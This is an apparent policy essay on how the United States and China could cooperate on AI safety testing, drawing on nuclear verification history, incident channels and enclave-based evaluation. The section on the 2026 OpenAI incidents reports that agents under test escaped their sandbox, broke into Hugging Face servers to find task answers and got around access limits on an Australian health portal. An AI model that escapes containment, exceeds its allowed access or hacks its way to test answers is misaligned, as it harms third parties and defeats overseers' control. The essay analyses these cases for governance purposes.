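In 1996 the Americans also suggested that the two sides jointly analyse seismic signals from mining, to help distinguish them from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing information about the yields of past tests.

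China had good reason to worry. Americans who visited its nuclear weapons sites learned how deep the test tunnels were and what rock surrounded them. This later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

The exchange continued after China reorganised the agencies supervising it in early 1998, but the American espionage scandal that followed ended it. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, quotes the committee's complaints about the laboratories. The committee alleged that Chinese scientists had used visits to gather intelligence and identify American scientists they could approach for secrets, and that Washington had never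 properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against their benefits.

Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, replied that officials and scientists had recognised the danger from the start and taken steps to manage it, which the committee did not discuss. Livermore had an interest in defending the programme, but according to the Pulitzer Center, American nonproliferation experts also doubted the allegations, and China denied them. The allegations still ended the exchange. The best-known criminal case of the period, against the former Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee, largely collapsed in 2000.

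The two countries later resumed work on less sensitive subjects. They held another nuclear security demonstration in Beijing in 2005, and their physicists then worked together at a Chinese training centre. But Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging them to restart the exchange between weapons laboratories.

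### Regular talks about encounters at sea

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for meetings between American and Chinese officers on how to avoid dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter still collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot.

The officers discuss recent encounters, review how both militaries have followed a separate set of 2014 safety rules, and choose topics for the next meeting. They do not jointly measure anything, and no outsider decides whose account of an encounter is correct.

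The US and Chinese militaries do not agree on what problem their maritime talks should address. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) said the April 2025 meeting in Shanghai was meant to reduce unsafe and unprofessional behaviour by Chinese forces. AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* reports that the Chinese defence ministry complained about American reconnaissance and military exercises near China. Both sides can keep making these complaints indefinitely, which limits what the meetings achieve but lets each side attend without conceding anything.

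The meetings have stopped when tensions were high. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in Hawaii in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed the previous November to restore military contacts. During those 20 months, the two militaries had one fewer way to discuss dangerous incidents, when such incidents were perhaps more likely.

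Since then the talks have continued through a change of American president and a trade war. Officers met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii in November 2025 and May 2026. Global Times reported that they held their latest meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, and that the officers agreed on topics for 2027.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren write that such talks have survived because the two sides met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and both got practical value from them.

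### How the three cases compare

| Case | What the two sides measured or exchanged | Who could check it | What stayed hidden | Political shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yields of two explosions | Both governments, with their own instruments | Bomb designs; much of the data, from the public | None serious during the experiment |
| Laboratory exchange, 1990s | Ways to guard and account for nuclear material | Both teams, in one Chinese facility | Weapon designs, past yields, China's total stocks | Ended after espionage allegations |
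| Maritime agreement, since 1998 | Accounts of encounters and views on safety rules | No joint checking | Military plans and operations | China suspended meetings in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |

Of the three arrangements, the one that reveals the least has lasted the longest, but three cases are too few to establish a rule. The laboratory exchange is probably the closest precedent for AI testing, because it involved the same two countries and much of the sensitive knowledge was in the scientists' heads. An American official who approved joint AI tests today would have to expect a similar investigation, however careful the safeguards were.

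### Why AI is harder to measure than an explosion

Measuring the yield of a nuclear explosion requires judgement, even though the yield is a definite physical quantity. Van der Vink and Paine report that for Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test, analysts got an average estimate of 110 kilotons when they used 4.5 milliseconds of shock wave data, and 60 kilotons when they used a narrower selection. The analysts knew which selection to trust from experience with earlier explosions in similar rock. AI testers cannot check whether their elicitation was good enough by looking up a model's true ability.

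Random errors in yield estimates go in both directions, so a country that kept testing above the limit would probably be caught. Weak elicitation, however, always makes an AI model look less capable. If testers don't know the prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, they will probably miss it in the second test as well as the first, so the reasoning behind the 1-in-1,600 figure does not apply.

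Hosts could have manipulated CORRTEX as well. Placing the bomb at one end of its container instead of in the middle could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, so accurate measurement required rules on where the bomb went. The equivalent for AI would be rules on elicitation, which are harder to share because elicitation methods are sensitive.

Unlike the yield of an explosion, a model's abilities can also change after its release. Developers add tools and retrain models, and users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards. Two governments that tested a model together in March might need to test it again in June. They would need a regular schedule like that of the maritime talks, rather than a single experiment like the one in 1988.

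Seismometers around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so each superpower could monitor the other's nuclear tests without permission. Outsiders have no comparable way to learn what a company's unreleased model can do. American testers can examine China's open-weight models without permission, but Chinese testers cannot examine closed American models in the same way.

The cases also differ in ownership. In 1988 the two governments controlled the bombs, the test sites and the official measurements, so they could invite each other in. An American president could not offer Chinese testers access to a company's closed model in the same way.

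Fourteen years before the experiment, the superpowers had also accepted a limit of 150 kilotons, so better measurement could settle a dispute over whether one of them was breaking it. The United States and China have not agreed on a threshold for any dangerous AI ability, so neither can accuse the other of crossing one. They also have no treaty waiting for ratification, so a joint test would not remove an obstacle to one.

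### Whether 1988 is still grounds for optimism

An optimist can reply that joint measurement of nuclear test yields also looked out of reach shortly before it happened. Disputes over verification blocked a complete test ban in the talks that began in 1958. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the limit on yields, and in September 1987 the two sides could not agree on a method for measuring them. Eleven months later, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada.

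The two governments began while they still disagreed about methods. Each side brought its own instruments, and they compared the results. American and Chinese testers could do the same with a model that both can already download, and learn how far their methods differ before trying to agree on a shared method.

This reply works well against the claim that political mistrust makes cooperation impossible. Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy within a few years of taking power in 1985, and van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle on the American side had always been political. Governments today could change their policies just as quickly.

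The comparison is less convincing on the technical problems. American scientists had developed CORRTEX in the mid-1970s, more than a decade before its use in Kazakhstan, and had tried it on their own tests in Nevada. Seismologists had spent even longer learning to estimate yields. When the politics changed, both sides had instruments that worked. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test AI models together now, they would still have no reliable way to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

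## Ways to cooperate on testing without revealing much

American and Chinese testers could start to cooperate before they can tell a weak model from a weak test. Researchers have made five main proposals. Under the least demanding, each country would only work on safety at home and publish some of the results. The most demanding would let one country test the other's closed models inside hardware that neither can inspect.

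### Working in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI systems safer to protect its own security, whatever the other does. Each would also publish some of this work and explain it to the other in official talks or, for less sensitive subjects, in meetings of outside experts. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

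The US could contribute its researchers' longer experience with frontier safety, and China its regulators' four years of making companies register and test their AI services. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how China writes and revises its technical standards, though he doesn't want Washington to copy Chinese regulation, much of which conflicts with American ideas about free speech.

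In return, each government gets a better idea of how well the other understands the dangers. Sheehan admits that American officials can't just believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously. But he thinks they can often tell, over a long conversation, whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. An official whose staff test for loss of control could presumably explain how they keep a model off the internet during the test.

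Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI figures in a column carried by Jewish World Review.

The weakness of Sheehan's approach is that each side chooses what to publish. A country could release thorough tests of harmless abilities and none of dangerous ones. SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 3.6% of the Chinese models it reviewed. Published research shows that a country has people working on a danger, but not whether its newest model is dangerous. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly. But it is hard to disrupt, because researchers can keep publishing even if diplomatic talks stop.

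### Exchanging methods but not results

The two sides could also tell each other how they test. Singer suggested in May 2026 that official talks start with how to organise red teams. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) had given a fuller list a month earlier. Its rule is to share methods of looking for dangers but not the details of what they find.

The two sides could compare methods for setting up red-teaming experiments, using AI models in place of human experts, and testing a model inside a product that writes software or browses the web. Each side would keep its specific tactics to itself.

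Knight and Singer also propose discussing wet-lab studies, which measure how much a model helps people with practical laboratory work. Researchers with different levels of training attempt a procedure in a secure laboratory with a model's help, and testers check whether they are faster or more accurate than they would be with published literature alone. Knight and Singer think the two countries could share advice on securing the laboratory and on choosing harmless experiments to stand in for dangerous ones, without sharing the techniques that experts use to get help from a model.

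One proposal would limit discussion of safeguards to tools that work from outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use. It would exclude methods that require access to the model's inner workings.

As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, and the two countries would have to agree on tests before they could try.

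Sharing a testing method can also reveal sensitive content. A harmless experiment is a good substitute for a dangerous one only if the same steps are difficult in both. A scientist who explained why a substitute was suitable could therefore reveal which steps in making a pathogen are hardest.

Some methods avoid this problem because they require no knowledge of weapons. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, the sealed computer environments in which testers run risky models (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

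MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want this kind of exchange to involve no negotiation. They would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda, and send technical experts along with senior officials. But the Chinese delegates in Geneva raised export controls, and future delegates may do the same.

Exchanging methods would improve each country's tests but would not make the scores comparable. Scores depend partly on the prompts, and Singer would withhold some of those.

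### The design of an incident channel

The presidents agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident. Godek and Elmgren, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have published the most developed design for such a channel. They propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They modeled the design on the maritime talks between the two countries' militaries.

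Elmgren and Koh explain in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* why the existing phone lines between the two governments are unsuitable for AI incidents. The defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Nobody answered calls on the hotline between the two capitals after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. The people at either end may also know too little about AI to judge what they are told.

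One proposal is a voluntary communication line between civilian agencies, which staff would use regularly for minor matters so that it works in an emergency. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, and the Foreign Ministry the Chinese end with the internet regulator. They would use the line to share technical facts about an incident, not to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

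Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require that harm has already happened, while broader ones include near misses. An earlier version of New York's AI safety law tied safety incidents to critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, whose clause on deceptive models can cover events before anyone is hurt.

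Experts who spoke to VOA also had different events in mind. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### The OpenAI incidents as a test case

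In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when agents got stuck on their tasks, they exploited flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers.

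Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. On 21 July it notified Hugging Face and announced that its models were responsible.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the US government could not have warned Beijing for nine days, because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion without being able to tell whether a person had ordered it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche has raised this danger, writing that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

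A channel would have been most useful here for letting Chinese officials describe the intrusion and ask whether an American company was running a test. American officials could then have asked developers to search their logs. Excluding hostile acts by states is difficult because in the first days, when a message would help most, neither government may know whether the incident is a hostile act.

The Australian case was slower. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around the access restrictions on a government health statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it to an American ally. A hotline between governments would not have helped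 during those 84 days unless OpenAI had told Washington first.

OpenAI said its agents had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that it had found no evidence that they had accessed patient records. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

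Many events are smaller still. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents doing ordinary data retrieval had probed three other websites for weaknesses after failing to get the data. One was Data USA, which publishes American government statistics. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce considered the activity minor and saw no evidence that the agents had exploited any weaknesses.

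The table applies three possible triggers to these events, as if each target had been in the other country.

| Event in 2026 | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Elmgren and Koh: danger needing an urgent, large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Data USA, May | No, as far as anyone knows | No | No |
| Australian health portal, June | Yes | No | No |
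| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Probably not | Debatable |

Triolo's trigger could produce a lot of notices, most about trivial events. The two stricter triggers might have produced no notice of the most serious known escape of AI agents from a test.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the International Health Regulations, which suggest a compromise. A country must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak if it judges that the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Countries could use similar criteria for AI incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as unusual and able to cross borders, even if nobody could yet say how serious it was.

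A notice can be useful without revealing much. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named one of the models, described the kind of test and said it had reported an unknown software flaw to the product's maker. It did not explain how to exploit the flaw. A week later it added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. First notices will often be incomplete, so the channel would need a way to correct them.

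The later review could also help the other country's testers. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. A Chinese developer could learn from this to watch for impossible tasks and offer its agents an acceptable way to give up.

But the channel can carry only what companies have noticed and reported, and both countries' reporting rules have gaps. It would also reveal dangers only after something had gone wrong. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss incidents that are already public, which would at least let them practise.

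### Common tests of open models

The two governments could each put the same questions to a model that anyone can download, running it on their own computers. They would contribute questions, settings and their testers' time. If their scores differed, they could compare logs to look for the reason, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama in 2024.

Alternatively, a third country could run the tests, and Singapore has the most relevant experience. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the multilingual exercise that the International Network presented in February 2025. Participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They also checked how well an AI judge's verdicts matched human reviewers'. No American or Chinese testers took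 part, but an exercise between the two countries would face the same problems of translation and grading.

Singapore could also write new questions and show them to both governments only after the test, so neither could train a model on them in advance. Neither government would have to reveal its private questions to the other. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could talk to each side about managing AI risks. Washington showed in September that it can interrupt British access to closed American models, but it could not easily do this with a model that can already be downloaded.

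These tests would provide direct evidence about models that criminals can also download. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the two countries increasingly share an interest in overseeing the most advanced open-weight models. If both countries agreed that such a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as propaganda.

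However, the arrangement would be uneven because the best American models are closed. Chinese officials might reasonably ask why only their country's strongest models were being examined. A fair programme could start with one open model from each country, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3, but testers would still learn nothing about the closed American models that worry Beijing most.

Testers would still have to write questions on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and those questions would have to be safe to share. Testers would also have little recent work to build on. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise by the International Network since July 2025.

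### Testing inside sealed hardware

Closed models need a different approach, because the developer won't share the weights and the tester doesn't want to share the questions. A secure enclave is meant to solve this. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This check, called attestation, shows outsiders that the enclave is running the program they agreed to and not a modified version that copies their data.

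Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, turn this into a procedure for testing a model:

1. The developer and the tester agree to run a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. This gives that side the power to switch the machine off but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks that the software is what it expects.
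3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the tester uploads the encrypted questions. Each also submits the code it needs.
4. Both sides review and approve the code. If a side wants to hide part of its code, the hidden part may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

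The researchers compare the basic idea to two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each enters their balance into a trusted program, which reports who is richer and deletes the figures. A version for governments could report only whether a model had scored above an agreed threshold.

The first trials were small. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the UK institute and Anthropic to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology data set. The test showed that the software worked, but it involved no valuable secrets.

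The 2026 trials used a model and test questions that were actually secret. Google put its closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The questions, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve collection that no model had processed before. AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI, uploaded the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content. The Singapore test is the closest so far to what a government would want, and it suggests that a third country could eventually examine closed models as well as open ones.

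An earlier prototype addressed how to know that the model a company sells is the one it tested. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had the enclave publish a signed record linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. A user can later check that an answer came from the model with that record. The prototype ran on ordinary processors, so it was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. It also cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Newer chips have largely removed this penalty. Trask and colleagues put theirs at under 5%.

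### Why rivals might not trust the hardware

Google's trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Gemini ran on some of Google's own code, which the researchers could not fully inspect or limit to approved functions, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. That may be fine between an American company and an American non-profit, but a Chinese institute would have to rely on the company it was testing.

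The chips raise a similar problem. An enclave protects the data inside it as long as the manufacturer and the company that runs the computers do not collude against the user. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google are all American, and Beijing might suspect that Washington could make them do so. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese chip.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that if several kinds of hardware produce the same result, each party can rely on the kind it trusts. The US and China could therefore run the test on chips from both countries, but every machine would then hold the secrets, and breaking one enclave would be enough to leak them.

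Physical access is another weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, in which an attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory and its socket to extract secrets. Both require access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre offers some protection. When the two parties are rivals, however, the guards may work for the other side. A data centre in Singapore monitored by inspectors from both countries might be acceptable, though the developer would have to send its weights there.

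*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that the two sides have no chip that both trust. It proposes a separate device that records the data going in and out of a group of AI computers for inspectors to check later. So far this is only a schematic design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states could spend billions of dollars trying to defeat any such system.

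### Proving a result with mathematics

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chipmaker. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to specific model weights without disclosing them, then runs the model and attaches a proof that the answer came from those weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this to a DeepSeek model, so the technique already exists for the kind of model American testers care about.

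These proofs hide the model from the tester, but they do not by themselves hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. They also take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system on a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would take about four and a half days even if each answer needed only one proof, and frontier models are far larger.

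The same paper offers a much faster method that takes milliseconds, but its security does not rest on the standard cryptographic assumptions. Its proofs must also include some of the model's weights, which a developer may not want to show a rival. Special chips could speed up the older methods, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that only three of the 20 designs it reviewed had been tried on machine learning.

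Even a perfect proof would establish only that a particular model gave particular answers. The model might still have a dangerous ability that a better prompt would have brought out, and the developer might not have submitted its strongest model. Sealed testing may make dangerous abilities harder to find, because eliciting them well usually means watching a model fail, changing the approach and trying again. Testers could do some of this inside an enclave, but they would learn more about the model with each extra round.

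Legal problems may also stop the two countries before technical ones do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, makes this point about legal, commercial and sovereignty problems in general, but does not cover verification between the United States and China. A company that sent closed weights to an enclave abroad could need an American licence at short notice, even if the weights were well encrypted.

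The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Information exposed | Legal barriers | What it would show about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work with open publication | Whatever each side chooses to publish | Low for the US; Chinese secrecy law may limit what institutes release | Which dangers a country is studying, but little about its newest models |
| Exchange of methods | Test designs, without prompts or results | Depends on the subject; highest for cyber and biological tests | How well the other side tests, but nothing about a particular model |
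| Incident channel | The time, type and effects of an incident, and possibly a software flaw | Gaps in companies' reporting duties; Chinese limits on sharing unpublished flaws | Failures that have already happened and that someone has noticed |
| Common tests of open models | Shared questions, settings and logs; the model is already public | Low for public material; private methods may need a licence | What models that anyone can download are able to do |
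| Sealed hardware or cryptographic proofs | An agreed result, or much more if the protection fails | High; closed weights and advanced chips may need a US licence | How one closed model did on one test, but not its full ability |

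## Whether a non-binding declaration is a useful first step

American and Chinese testers could exchange methods, or run the same test questions on an open model, without another declaration. Supporters of declarations think such work becomes more likely once leaders have endorsed its purpose. Sceptics reply that governments sign declarations because the texts change nothing. Political scientists have debated a similar question for decades, mostly about arms control, trade and pollution.

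### Why governments choose texts that bind nobody

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) explains why states often prefer informal agreements to treaties. States can reach informal agreements quickly and quietly, without needing a legislature to ratify them, and can easily change or abandon them later. A treaty makes a promise more credible because a country stakes its reputation on keeping it. An informal promise is less visible, so breaking it does less damage to the country's reputation.

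Governments use informal agreements for serious matters too. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with one. Lipson also describes SALT II, an arms treaty the United States never ratified. In 1981 the State Department announced that the country "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets did the same. President Reagan repeated this in 1985 while accusing Moscow of violations. Rivals can evidently maintain an informal agreement for years without much trust, though Reagan had earlier left it unclear which parts of the treaty he would observe.

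A non-binding declaration can be agreed faster than a treaty, which is an advantage in AI. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, but they didn't ratify it until 1990. Even if ratifying an AI treaty took only a tenth as long, better models would probably have replaced the ones its negotiators had in mind.

The declarations that both countries endorsed have three weaknesses: they create no legal duty, their wording is loose, and they leave nobody in charge of interpreting them. But a non-binding text can be precise. The two governments could use one to agree on the number of attempts per task and the format of the logs.

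A precise non-binding declaration may be enough for two testers if neither gains by departing from it. For example, testers who want to compare scores will want to use the same definition of a successful attempt. Sharing test results is harder, because each government would prefer to see its rival's results and keep its own secret.

### Whether states promise only what they would do anyway

By the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states usually comply with international agreements and rarely need the threat of punishment. They concluded that when a state falls short, consultation, technical help and more openness work better than sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply, but did not accept that these methods work better than sanctions.

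They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States also choose which agreements to make, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose agreements that required little of them.

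Downs and colleagues therefore define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

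By this standard, the Bletchley Declaration was shallow. Its signatories left each country to develop its own tests, which the United States and China would probably have done anyway. The New Delhi Declaration was shallower still. The United States endorsed it a day after the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew the same inference as Downs and colleagues, saying that the wide endorsement, especially by a government that had refused to sign in Paris, showed that the AI industry approved of the text.

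Scholars on the other side of the debate partly answer this by arguing that openness deters cheating. A government has less to gain from a violation if it expects others to discover it, even if nobody would punish the violation. This works when others can observe the behaviour, but it helps less with AI evaluation, because a government that withholds a result or asks its testers not to try very hard has a good chance of going unnoticed.

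### An illustration of when sharing pays

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when a declaration could affect a government's decision to share. Let p be the chance that the rival reciprocates, b the gain if it does, and c the cost of exposing the information. Sharing pays if

p × b > c.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to share its cyber test results, with b = 10 and c = 6. Sharing is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. If a declaration raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected gain rises from 2 to 3, which is still less than c. The government keeps its results secret, as it would have without the declaration.

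If the government shares only its methods, c falls to 2, and sharing is worthwhile when p is above 0.2. Before the declaration, p was exactly 0.2, so the same small rise in trust is now enough to make sharing worthwhile.

| What the government shares | Gain b | Cost c | p must exceed | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | Does not pay | Does not pay |
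| Methods, if they are as useful as results | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | Breaks even | Pays |
| Methods, if they are half as useful | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The last row is a reason for caution, because methods without results may be less useful to both sides. Sharing only methods helps if it reduces the harm from exposure by more than it reduces the benefit.

The calculation also assumes that a declaration raises p. A government that intends to share nothing can sign a vague text as easily as one that intends to share a lot, so a signature is weak evidence of a government's plans. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing authorised a named institute to release specified results, or if Washington promised not to penalise a company for taking part.

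Repeated exchanges of test methods could change each side's incentives over time. Neither side can currently punish the other by cutting off such an exchange, because none exists. Once a modest exchange exists and both sides find it useful, each has something to lose by cheating. This is probably the best theoretical argument for starting small, though it supports a small exchange more than it supports a declaration.

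### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The United States and China have made a non-binding promise about technology before. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

Nine months later, security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping the promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by 90% in two years.

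The figures came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups suspected of working from China or for its government, and counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, including 182 in the United States. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Some lasted for years, so the same break-in could be counted in many months.

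But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. FireEye described the agreement as one event among changes that had been under way for years. Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Researchers had publicly exposed several Chinese operations. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against employees of a foreign state. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also links the decline to those charges.

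The promise itself may have resulted from American pressure. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, news reports said the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. Hacking was already falling, and FireEye saw a further dip just before the visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Even the size of the decline is uncertain. FireEye could see mainly what happened on its customers' networks, so it could have mistaken stealthier hacking for less hacking. It also counted break-ins of every kind, while the presidents had ruled out only commercial theft. Commercial theft is hard to separate from other spying because stolen navigation software, for example, could help both a company and an army. Lawfare pointed out that FireEye's report listed break-ins at chip makers and other American technology firms after the agreement.

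In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and using that access to hack clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security and said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, also accused China of breaking promises to Britain and the G20, SecurityWeek reported. No court had tested these accusations.

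The case is therefore weak evidence that a non-binding promise changes behaviour, but it shows fairly clearly that governments can invoke one later. American officials could do this because the two presidents had ruled out a particular act and the victims had some chance of detecting it. The AI declarations that both countries endorsed don't specify any testing, or failure to test, that would violate them.

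### How companies have kept their voluntary promises

Researchers have checked whether AI companies kept some of their many non-binding promises to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from companies in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights.

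The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies using evidence each had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company may have kept its promise and still scored low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights. High scores may also reflect work that companies had already planned, rather than any effect of the promise. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments and for wording some of them so vaguely that nobody could tell what would fulfil them.

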